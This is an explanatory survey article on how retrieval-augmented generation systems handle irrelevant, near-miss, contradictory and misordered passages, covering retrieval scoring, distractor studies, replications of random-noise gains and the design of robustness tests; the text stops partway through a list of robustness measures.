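# Robustness of retrieval-augmented generation to irrelevant, noisy and misordered documents

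## How retrieved passages reach an answer, and what counts as noise

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system called the retriever scores pieces of documents against a question and returns the highest-scoring ones. A language model, called the generator, then reads those pieces together with the question and writes the answer. Organisations use RAG when the facts they need are too recent or too private for a model to have learned in training.

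Search results usually contain noise, such as passages that have nothing to do with the question, nearly answer it, or contradict other passages. A RAG system is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct despite this noise.

### From a question to an answer

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo" to show what a generator receives. The question passes through every stage of an ordinary system.

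Before it receives any questions, the system splits its documents into passages, usually of one or a few paragraphs. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and Cuconasu and colleagues did the same. OpenAI's search service, according to its guide *Retrieval*, defaults to passages of 800 tokens (words or fragments of words), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. A split in the wrong place can separate a fact from the sentence that names its subject, so some noise arises before any search takes place.

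**Scoring by shared words.** The standard formula is BM25, which adds up a contribution from each word of the question. *MultiReQA* (2020) gives the score of a passage D for a question Q as:

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

The sum runs over the words q of the question. f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length in words, and avgdl is the average passage length. IDF (inverse document frequency) is a weight that grows as a word gets rarer in the collection, so "falcon" counts for far more than "before". The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b sets how strongly the formula lowers the scores of long passages. With the settings that Karpukhin and colleagues chose (k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4), a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes its IDF weight,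 and one that occurs ten times contributes 1.74 times that weight.

**Scoring by embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A passage's score is usually the dot product of its embedding and the question's, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Passage embeddings do not depend on the question, so the system computes them once, in advance.

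OpenAI illustrates the difference between word overlap and embedding similarity with the question "When did we go to the moon?". The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" shares no words with the question, so it scores 0% on a simple measure of word overlap, but it scores 65% on embedding similarity. A sentence about eating moon cake scores 40% on word overlap and 28% on embedding similarity.

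Embedding retrievers have their own weakness with rare names. When Karpukhin and colleagues asked who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones, their embedding retriever returned a passage about a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl, while BM25 found the right passage. But BM25 wrongly returned a passage about British Cycling when the question was about the body of water between England and Ireland.

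Neither method has replaced the other. In *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents with documents averaging 13,376 tokens, BM25 consistently beat embedding retrievers built on large language models. Embedding retrievers did better on another benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, whose documents are about half as long and tend to have the answer near the top. OpenAI's service can run both methods and combine their rankings.

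The system keeps the k best-scoring passages, where k is the retrieval depth. OpenAI's service returns at most ten by default. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested depths from 5 to 100.

**Reranking (optional).** A reranker is a model that processes the question and a passage together and gives the passage a new score. This is more accurate than comparing their embeddings but slower, because the model must process every passage again for each question. Systems therefore rerank only a short list of passages from the retriever.

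The system puts the remaining passages into a prompt with an instruction and the question. In the template that Cuconasu and colleagues used, the instruction comes first and the question last. The model must extract an answer of at most five tokens from one of the documents, or reply "NO-RES" if none contains it. It generates its response one token at a time, conditioning each token on everything before it. The model's training also influences every token, so the answer need not come from the passages.

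For the Falcon question, Cuconasu and colleagues gave the model only the correct passage, which stated that Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game. The model answered "Han Solo".

### Why near-misses rank high

That error happened during reading, but many others begin during the search because both scoring methods measure how closely a passage resembles the question. A passage can be very similar to the question without answering it. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) calls this the semantic-answerability gap.

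In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested whether embedding retrievers score a passage higher when it contains the answer. They used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence stating each fact, so they could remove the answer from a passage without changing the rest. Two of the retrievers tested, Dragon+ and Dragon-RoBERTa, clearly scored the version with the answer higher, but Contriever, which was trained without labelled questions, did not. Other features often affected the score more. Passages scored higher when they were short, had the key sentence at the start, or spelled a name exactly as the question did. Repeating the name also helped, but less.

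The researchers then paired a passage that had these features but no answer with one that contained the answer. For "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the first passage repeated the game's title and said it had received mixed reviews. The second named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, eight retrievers scored the passage with the answer higher only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time. Real documents seldom bury a fact this way, so these figures are a worst case and don't measure how often an ordinary search fails. But the mechanism is general, because an embedding summarises a whole passage before the question is known, and unrelated text dilutes the sentence that contains the answer.

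There is also a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of n passages in which every possible set of k passages should be the top result for some question. They required a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score inside the set and the highest score outside it, with every embedding scaled to length one. The number of entries d in each embedding must then satisfy:

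d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k passages that can be chosen from n. Each set needs its own question embedding, these embeddings must lie at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions can hold only a limited number of them. For a million passages and γ = 0.1, the embeddings therefore need at least 52 dimensions at k = 10 and 3,296 at k = 1,000.

At the depths most RAG systems use, that bound is mild, since current embeddings have from several hundred to about 4,000 entries. The practical limit seems much tighter. Weller and colleagues also fitted embeddings directly to the correct results, with no language involved, which is the best case for any retriever. Extrapolating from small trials, they estimated that embeddings with 768 entries can retrieve every possible pair of passages only in collections of up to about 1.7 million. Karpukhin and colleagues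 used 768 entries for 21 million passages. Users ask for a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so the estimate is hard to convert into an error rate. Even so, leading embedding models did badly on a test that Weller and colleagues built from sentences such as "Jon likes apples" and questions such as "who likes apples?".

The simplest cause of noise is that a retriever set to return ten passages returns ten, even if fewer are useful. If only two passages in the collection answer the question, at least eight of the ten do not. A minimum score can shorten the list, but OpenAI warns that a high threshold may also exclude useful passages.

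### Kinds of noise

The table sorts retrieval noise into five kinds. The examples are invented, and all use the question "Who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo?"

| Kind of noise | Example |
|---|---|
| Random passage: drawn from the collection without regard to the question | "The Irish Sea is connected to the North Atlantic at both ends." |
| Distractor: related to the question, but does not answer it | "Chewbacca served for years as co-pilot of the Millennium Falcon." |
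| Partial evidence: holds some of what the answer needs | "Han Solo won the ship in a card game." (The passage does not name the loser.) |
| Contradictory passages: support different answers | One passage names Lando Calrissian as the previous owner, and another names a smuggler from a fan's story. |
| Good passages in a bad order | The passage that names Calrissian stands tenth of twenty in the prompt. |

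Random passages seldom reach the top of a real ranking, but researchers add them to separate the effect of extra text from that of misleading text. Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random passages raised accuracy by up to 35%, but *The Powerless Noise* (2026) found that this benefit disappeared for several modern instruction-tuned models.

Working retrievers routinely return distractors. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, for which the retriever returns a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse. Some distractors are much more harmful than others. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) scores each one by the probability that a model answers from the passage when it should decline to answer.

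Partial evidence matters most for questions that need several facts. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model can still answer if it learned the missing fact in training, but otherwise it may guess.

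Studies use different terms for the same kind of noise, so comparing them requires checking the definitions. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) divides noise into relevant, irrelevant and counterfactual, and *NOVA* (2026) divides it similarly. "Relevant noise" in this division is roughly what the table lists as a distractor. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) has seven types, including spelling mistakes and stray web links, and calls a distractor "supportive noise". The counterfactual passages in *NOVA* are written deliberately, whereas contradictions in ordinary collections arise from neglect, for instance when an outdated page stays online next to its replacement.

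### What robustness requires

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, set two conditions for a model that is robust to retrieval:

- when the retrieved text is relevant, it should improve the model's performance
- when the retrieved text is irrelevant, it should not hurt performance.

In both cases, the model's answer is compared with its closed-book answer, which it gives from its training alone. Yoran and colleagues show a failure of the second condition with the question "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?". Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, answered correctly with no passages but incorrectly when given text about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing the character Cooper Barrett. Adding the top Google result lowered the same model's accuracy on two of five question sets.

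It is hard for a model to benefit from good passages without being harmed by bad ones. A model that copies from whatever it reads can be misled, and ignoring every passage prevents this but also removes the benefit. Yoran and colleagues found this when they used a passage only if a second model judged that it supported the answer. The check prevented the harm but also threw away relevant passages.

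The two conditions do not cover the number of passages or their order, so Cao and colleagues extended the definition. They require that answers with retrieval be at least as good as answers without it, that adding passages never make an answer worse, and that reordering the passages not change the answer.

### Measuring what the retriever delivers

Two measures describe a retriever's output. Recall at k is the share of questions for which the top k passages include at least one that contains the answer. Precision at k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant. (In other kinds of search, recall often means the share of all relevant documents found, which is a different quantity.)

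Suppose a retriever returns ten passages for the Falcon question, and only those at ranks 3 and 7 contain the answer.

| k | Answer in the top k? | Precision at k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0% |
| 3 | Yes | 33% |
| 5 | Yes | 20% |
| 7 | Yes | 29% |
| 10 | Yes | 20% |

For a single question, the middle column is either yes or no. Recall at k is the proportion of questions in a set that get a yes, so if 150 of 200 questions have an answer somewhere in their top ten, recall at 10 is 75%. Recall can never fall as k grows, but precision usually does, because the best matches come first. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues measured recall at 20 of 78.4% for their embedding retriever and 59.1% for BM25. Recall at 100 was 85.4% and 73.7%, respectively.

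Recall does not measure how much noise a retriever passes to the generator, so it is useful to also report how many of the retrieved passages are relevant. In *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021), several retrievers had similar recall at 20, but one of them returned noticeably more relevant passages, and therefore less noise, in its top 20.

### From retrieval to accuracy

Neither measure gives the accuracy of the final answers. For that it helps to sort questions by whether the retrieved text, taken as a whole, holds enough information for a definite and plausible answer, which Joren and colleagues call sufficient context. If S is the share of questions with sufficient context, then:

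accuracy = S × (accuracy when the context is sufficient) + (1 − S) × (accuracy when it is not)

In a hypothetical case where the retrieved context is sufficient for 70% of questions (S = 0.70), and the generator correctly answers 85% of those and 30% of the rest, its accuracy is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.685, or 68.5%.

The last term is often larger than people expect. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, partly by using what they had learned in training. S was only about 0.45 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several facts, because the context was insufficient in 55.4% of cases. Recall at k only approximates S, since a passage can contain the right name without supporting it as the answer.

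The identity is true by definition, but changing one term can change another. Suppose the builder of the invented system raises k from 5 to 20, and S rises from 0.70 to 0.80. If the generator's accuracy with sufficient context stayed at 85%, overall accuracy would rise from 68.5% to 74%. But the fifteen extra passages are mostly distractors. If they reduce that 85% to 76%, overall accuracy becomes 0.80 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.668, which is lower than before even though the retriever finds the evidence for more questions.

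## How irrelevant and near-miss passages cause wrong answers

A generator can answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the passage it needs, because another passage points to a different answer. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) described this kind of distraction. Later experiments measured which passages cause wrong answers and how much they reduce accuracy.

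### The distracting effect

To score a passage, Amiraz and colleagues give a model the question and that passage alone. The prompt tells the model to answer from the document, to leave its own knowledge aside, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the document holds no answer. The distracting effect (DE) is:

DE = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)

The researchers first discard every passage that contains or implies the correct answer, so the model should decline to answer for the rest. They then calculate each passage's DE as one minus the probability the model assigns to the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", without having it write an answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a DE of 0.1.

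With only one passage in the prompt, the score measures that passage's effect without interference from others. It also takes little compute and doesn't require a second model as a judge.

However, DE does not measure which answer the model would give. A model that ignores the instruction to decline and answers correctly from memory scores as high as one that copies a wrong name from the passage. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use DE mainly to compare passages for the same question, since answering from memory should affect those scores in a similar way. DE also depends on how readily a model declines. Falcon-3-3B often failed to decline when instructed, so most passages got a high score regardless of their content. Finally, DE is measured without the gold passage, so it cannot show how a model behaves when it has both the gold passage and a distractor.

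### Types of distractor

Search does not find a strong distractor for every question, so Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of distractor. The table illustrates them with the question "What movie has the song on the road again?", whose answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The related-topic and modal examples condense passages from the paper, and the hypothetical and negation examples are invented.

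| Type | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discusses something close to the question without answering it | "Willie Nelson's 'Always on My Mind' features in the 1982 film *The Soldier*." |
| Hypothetical | Gives a different answer that holds only in an imagined situation | "Had Nelson written the song a year earlier, it would have appeared in *The Electric Horseman*." |
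| Negation | Names a wrong answer and denies it | "Nelson did not write the song for the 1984 film *Songwriter*." |
| Modal statement | Names a wrong answer with a warning that it may not be true | "Many people believe, wrongly, that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*." |

The modal example also denies the claim, so the types overlap.

The modal passage had a lower DE for larger Llama models, at 0.97 with 3 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B), 0.31 with 8 billion (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.04 with 70 billion (Llama-3.3-70B). The related-topic passage scored 0.03 or less for all three. The modal passage seems to mislead because it links a film to the song in the question, whereas the related-topic passage links films to other songs. Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" even when the prompt also contained a passage naming the correct film.

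Passages from an ordinary search can be worse than any of these. For a question about when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, the retriever and reranker returned a Wikipedia passage that gives the date Funimation's dub began there, September 29, 2007, but an earlier dub had reached the channel in April 2005. The passage had a DE of 1.00 for all seven models tested. It contains no false statements, and someone who read only that passage might well give the same wrong date.

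Of the written passage types, modal statements were the most distracting and related-topic passages the least. Retrieved passages were among the most distracting on average, but for about 48% of questions, some other method produced a more distracting passage than search with a reranker did, so a test built only from search results can miss weaknesses.

### Different models, same weaknesses

Amiraz and colleagues compared distracting effect (DE) scores across seven models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families. The rankings correlated strongly, so passages that distracted one model tended to distract the others. The researchers conclude that the distracting effect is largely a property of the passage.

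The order of passages by distracting effect (DE) is similar across models, but the size of the effect is not, as the song example shows. A passage about early airbag patents had a DE of 0.95 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.00 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Because the order is similar, developers can use a small open model to help find difficult test passages for a larger one, although its scores will not predict the larger model's error rate. For the same reason, switching to another model of similar size is unlikely to remove the problem.

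### Adding one distractor to the right passage

Amiraz and colleagues next tested prompts containing a gold passage and one distractor, using questions from Natural Questions. They call a distractor hard if its DE is above 0.8 and weak if it is below 0.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% of the scores fell in one of these two ranges. Each figure below is an average over the two possible orders of the passages.

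| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Loss from hard distractor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
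| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |

The prompt always contains the evidence, so the losses come from reading errors rather than retrieval errors. One hard distractor lowers scores by roughly 6 to 11 points, while a weak one lowers them by 0.5 to 5.4. Larger models within a family lose less, but the 70B model's loss is still about half the 3B model's.

These results also support DE as a measure. The researchers scored each distractor without the gold passage, and the scores still predicted which distractors would do more harm when the gold passage was included.

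### True passages about the wrong year, place or person

Many near-misses state a fact correctly, but about something slightly different from what the question asks. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such passages with 959 multiple-choice questions. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, while the near-miss correctly gives the wage on January 1, 2016. For comparison, the researchers wrote a false passage that assigned the 2016 wage to 2015, so both passages supported the same wrong option. One of the other options was "Insufficient information".

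They tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and counted only questions that each model had answered correctly without any passage. This is how often the models then switched to the wrong answer that the passage supported:

| Passages in the prompt | True but about something else | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading passage and gold passage | 0.9% | 21.0% |

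OLMo-2-13B raises the figure for true passages on their own. It switched 72.8% of the time, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. The kind of mismatch may also matter. Passages about a different person or thing with the same name misled the models in 73.6% of cases, compared with 7.6% for one set of questions about places. Those two sets came from different sources, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap.

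Models make some of these errors because they fail to notice the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a near-miss applied to the question, they correctly said no in only 62.4% of cases, even though every passage stated its year, place or subject. Of the near-misses that a model correctly rejected in this check, 20.3% still led it to the wrong answer. The check and the question were separate requests, so the model may not have made the same judgement while answering.

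The two tests differ in difficulty, which may explain why the 0.9% is so far below the 6 to 11 points that Amiraz and colleagues measured with a gold passage present. In *MisleadQA*, each passage is a single explicit claim, and the models already know the answer. Amiraz and colleagues used whole paragraphs, included questions the models could not already answer, and selected distractors for their high DE. Wang and colleagues say that their setting may understate how often near-misses mislead models in practice. A clear gold passage probably protects well against a clearly labelled near-miss, but less well when the model must infer which year or person a paragraph concerns.

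### Why better retrieval brings worse distractors

A better retriever returns more relevant passages but does not solve the problem, because the irrelevant passages it still returns are harder to recognise.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, separated the two effects by giving models exactly one gold passage per question and a growing number of passages without the answer. They retrieved the extra passages with the embedding retrievers e5 or Contriever or with BM25, or drew them at random. On Natural Questions, e5 was the best of the three retrievers and BM25 the weakest.

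Accuracy generally fell as the number of extra passages grew, and passages from stronger retrievers did more harm. Gemini-1.5-Pro stayed accurate when the extra passages were random, but not when they were retrieved. Jin and colleagues point out that popular tests of long prompts overstate models' robustness in RAG because they hide one fact among random text.

Precision at k does not capture this difference because it weights all irrelevant passages equally. In a separate test with ordinary search results, e5 retrieved a higher share of relevant passages than BM25, yet accuracy dropped more sharply with e5 as the number of passages rose.

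In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues found something similar with ADORE, a retriever trained partly on difficult near-misses, which they hoped would separate relevant passages from distractors more reliably. Llama-2-7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone, 39.7% with two distractors from Contriever added, and 38.2% with two from ADORE added instead.

The likely reason is that a good retriever gives low scores to passages that are easy to recognise as irrelevant, so the irrelevant passages it ranks near the top are those that most resemble an answer. This resemblance can also mislead the generator. Amiraz and colleagues found that the average distracting effect (DE) of irrelevant passages was highest at the top of the ranking and decreased at lower positions. Reranking raised it in the top five positions, because an irrelevant passage that ranks high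 after reranking has scored well with both the retriever and the reranker.

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) counted how often this happens in realistic searches. They used questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which passages were relevant, and the DE scores came from Qwen-2.5-7B. BGE is an embedding retriever, and the reranker reordered the first 25 results. The last column gives Qwen's accuracy when it read the top five passages in rank order.

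| Search method | Questions with a hard distractor in the top 5 | In the top 10 | In the top 25 | Accuracy with the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.1% | 50.5% | 66.5% | 51.2% |
| BM25 and reranker | 49.3% | 59.6% | 66.5% | 59.3% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.0% |
| BGE and reranker | 52.7% | 65.5% | 76.1% | 68.5% |

With BGE, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten. With reranking, the share was 76% for Natural Questions and PopQA but 44.6% for TriviaQA. The top-25 column shows that the reranker only moves distractors already on the list closer to the top, where a system that keeps five or ten passages will include them.

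A model can answer correctly despite a hard distractor, so these percentages are not error rates. In the accuracy column, the methods that return the most hard distractors also give the most correct answers, because they find more of the evidence. The distractors reduce the benefit of a better retriever, but they did not cancel it in this test.

### Do random passages help?

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues reported gains from adding random passages to the prompt, and suggested that builders retrieve a few passages and fill the rest of the prompt with random ones. These gains are unexpected if near-misses do harm because they resemble an answer, since random passages should then have little effect.

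The headline gain of 35% is relative. Llama-2-7B answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four retrieved passages, and 25.3% after the researchers added fifteen random ones. When they used a gold passage instead and placed it next to the question, the results were less consistent:

- Llama-2-7B fell from 56.4% to 48.6% with one random passage, but reached 58.6% with fourteen.
- MPT-7B rose from 21.5% to about 29%.
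- Falcon-7B lost accuracy.

Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words to the retrieved passages also raised accuracy, so the benefit could not have come from information in the added text. Cuconasu and colleagues hypothesized that a model sometimes concentrates its attention on too few tokens and produces degenerate output, and that extra text prevents this.

*The Powerless Noise*, a replication, found a simpler explanation. It first reproduced the gain under the original settings, which combined the five-token limit, the "NO-RES" option and a cut-off after 15 tokens. It then tested newer models and changed the settings in stages.

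The cause was clearest with Llama-3-8B. Under the original settings, when it was given only the gold passage, 73.6% of its outputs contained a row of underscores followed by a copy of the instruction about answer length. Adding twelve random passages made this failure rarer, and the score rose from 14.6% to 68.7%. Llama-2-7B had different problems, including cut-off answers and "NO-RES" replies when the answer was in the prompt.

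With a proper chat format, a limit of 100 tokens and no "NO-RES" option, Llama-3-8B scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with fourteen random passages. Across the five models, adding fourteen random passages lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The earlier gain from adding random passages had come mostly from a weakened baseline. The one exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, which rose from 76.1% to 78.4% with a different prompt, which let it say it was unsure.

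The same flaws may have inflated the harm from distractors in *The Power of Noise*, where adding a single distractor beside the gold passage lowered Llama-2-7B's score by more than 13 points. The replication confirmed that drop, but only under the original settings. Amiraz and colleagues' results are better evidence of the effect's size because their prompt had neither the five-token limit nor the "NO-RES" option.

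Random text still improved accuracy in a separate experiment. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* used multiple-choice questions, where answers are less likely to be cut off. Adding off-topic passages to the gold passage raised average accuracy by 2.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 0.1 for Qwen2-7B. Meaningless strings of words raised it by 3.3 and 1.7 points, while related passages without the answer lowered it by 1.2 and 2.8.

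Some of the larger gains in that paper also seem to come from the baseline problem. On one question set, adding meaningless text raised the average accuracy of eight models by 7.5 points. Most of this came from Llama-2-13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%; the other seven gained 2.4 points on average. Meaningless text is unlikely to improve a model's understanding that much, so a fault in how Llama-2-13B answered the shorter prompt, without the added text, seems more likely.

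The paper proposes that such noise leads to clearer reasoning, more standard answer formats and greater confidence in the gold passage. Its evidence for the first two effects is weak. In a manual comparison of 100 outputs per question set, on average, reasoning was clearer with the noise in 37 cases and without it in 31, and formatting was better with the noise in 26 cases and without it in 23.

Adding random passages may therefore help slightly with some models and prompts, but there is no good case for doing so in a working system. The extra passages make each request longer and more expensive, and a better prompt brought much larger gains.

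### Whole documents and newer models

Most of these experiments used short passages and models from 2024 or earlier. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models with full documents. They took 270 questions about long PDFs, such as research papers and financial reports, and converted the documents to text. To each source document they added two or four others, each 10 to 40 pages long. The added documents were either random or on a similar topic, and they checked that the similar ones did not contain the answer.

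The random documents were similar-topic distractors selected for other questions. This kept the two groups alike in length and origin, so a difference in accuracy would mostly reflect the topic.

| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Two random documents added | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Two similar documents added | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
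| Four random documents added | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Four similar documents added | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Similar documents lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy more than random ones did, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four. The difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the two-document and four-document results. The other models were less consistent. Four similar documents lowered grok-4.3's accuracy by about six points compared with the source alone, but two did slightly less harm than two random documents. Gemini-3.5-flash's accuracy hardly changed, and it was higher with four similar documents than with four random ones. No model gained more than half a point from random documents.

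Luo and colleagues ran each test once and describe the effect as directional. They also did not match prompt lengths exactly. With two added documents, the prompts with similar documents were about 11% longer than those with random ones, which could explain part of the small gap.

The losses are smaller than those Amiraz and colleagues found with a single hard distractor. Newer models may be more robust, but the distractors also differ. Luo and colleagues chose documents for their similarity to the source document and did not measure their DE. A hard distractor usually contains something that looks like an answer to the question, but a 20-page report on the same subject may not.

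## Testing how well a system withstands noisy retrieval

The harm measured in a test depends heavily on how the tester chose the noise. Some tests add passages of a chosen kind to the prompt, which can show why answers go wrong. Others use whatever a real retriever returns, which shows how often answers go wrong.

### Chosen noise and real search results

To isolate the effect of one kind of noise, a tester adds it while keeping the question and the gold passage fixed, then attributes any change in accuracy to it. Early benchmarks used deliberately chosen noise, and Cao and colleagues describe two of them in their review of earlier work. Chen and colleagues built RGB (2023) and found that accuracy fell as the share of related but unhelpful documents rose. Thakur and colleagues built the multilingual NoMIRACL (2024), gave models only irrelevant passages, and found that the models sometimes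 made up answers.

Tests that add noise to the retrieved documents cannot show how often users would encounter it, because the tester decides how much to add. Testing with a real retriever's top k documents does show this, but a larger k adds evidence, distractors and length together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Tests that inject noise can also confuse distraction with missing evidence. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) replaced a share of the retrieved passages with random ones. When that share rose from 10% to 30%, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell 19%, from 0.548 to 0.442. The rate at which retrieval found the gold text fell 21%, from 0.711 to 0.561, so missing evidence could explain nearly all of the loss in F1. Adding noise while leaving the gold text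 in place would measure distraction separately.

*Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024) added distractors and shuffled the passages in the same test, and GPT-4o-mini's scores typically fell by 2–6%. The test reasonably imitates a poor search, but it can't separate the effect of the distractors from the effect of the order.

### Running a sound test

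A full test gives the model the same questions with several different prompts:

| Prompt contains | What the score shows |
|---|---|
| The question only | What the model knows without retrieval (the closed-book baseline) |
| The gold passage only | How well the model reads when nothing distracts it (the ceiling) |
| The gold passage and chosen noise | How much that noise harms reading |
| Noise only | Whether the model declines, answers from memory or is misled |
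| The retriever's top k | How the whole system performs in ordinary use |

*Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) used three of these conditions: no retrieval, gold retrieval and distracting retrieval.

Every model needs its own closed-book baseline. In *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that damages the documents in a collection, the baseline was 86.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing only their noisy-retrieval scores would therefore mix differences in robustness with the difference in baseline.

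A model can also score well by answering from memory and hardly using the passages. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, prevent this by changing the facts. They write each document with a placeholder for the answer, then fill it with several plausible values in turn. A document might give an award's founding year as 1954 in one run and 1961 in the next, and the model has to report the year given. The benchmark also grades noise by its source. Weak noise is about an unrelated subject, moderate noise is about a sibling of the right one (such as another year's edition of the same event), and hard noise gives general facts about the parent subject that may conflict with the specific answer. One drawback of swapping values is that a model loses points for giving a true fact instead of the false one in the document, even though this is sometimes the right choice in a working system.

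**Gold-only ceiling.** If a model fails with only the gold passage in the prompt, noise did not cause the failure. The question may be faulty, or the prompt may be, as when underscores in the prompt made random passages appear to improve results. Tan and colleagues tested several leading models on their questions without noise and found that more than one model failed on about 30% of the questions. They then checked and corrected those questions by hand.

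**Checking the noise.** A passage labelled irrelevant may state the answer in different words, or support a different answer that is also correct. A search for the answer's exact wording catches neither problem. A language model can check for both, but it makes errors, so a person should also read a sample of the passages.

**Comparing the same questions.** Suppose a model answers 200 of 400 questions correctly without retrieved passages and 220 with them. Accuracy rises by five percentage points, but retrieval could have corrected 60 answers and spoiled 40. A robustness test is meant to find those 40 failures, and only a question-by-question comparison reveals them. Using the same questions also makes the estimated gain more precise. In this example, its 95% confidence interval is 0.1 to 9.9 points. With different questions for each condition, the interval would be −1.9 to 11.9 points, and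 the gain could easily be due to chance.

Small tests can miss real effects. *RAGStress* used 700 questions for each combination of model, type of damage and severity. Even with that many questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.7 points.

To score short answers, Cao and colleagues first accept any output that contains the reference answer. Three language models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then vote on the rest. Any two of these judges agreed 91.8% of the time on average, but judges can agree and still be wrong. The first step is also lenient, since it would accept an answer that lists the right name beside two wrong ones. *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* scored answers by the share of the correct answer's words that they contained, and compared that score with human judgement on 100 cases from each dataset, a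 check small enough for any team to run.

Strict grading causes different errors. Tan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 models often shortened a full date to the month and year, while smaller models copied the text word for word and sometimes scored higher. Leaving out the day is a fault, but a different one from being misled by noise.

The instructions in the prompt affect the test result. *RAGStress* uses a neutral prompt that does not tell the model to distrust the passages, whereas *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* uses one that warns the model that the context may not help. Tan and colleagues criticise RGB and similar tests for telling models to refuse when the documents lack the answer, because this makes models that follow instructions well more likely to refuse. Builders should test with the prompt they will use in deployment and count refusals separately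 from wrong answers.

### Three measures of robustness

Average accuracy doesn't show which answers retrieval made worse, so Cao and colleagues turned the three conditions in their definition of robustness into measures that compare scores question by question. Let f(q, k, o) be the score for question q with k passages in order o, and let f(q, 0) be the closed-book score. For short answers, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

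- The **no-degradation rate** is the share of all combinations of q, k and o for which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0).
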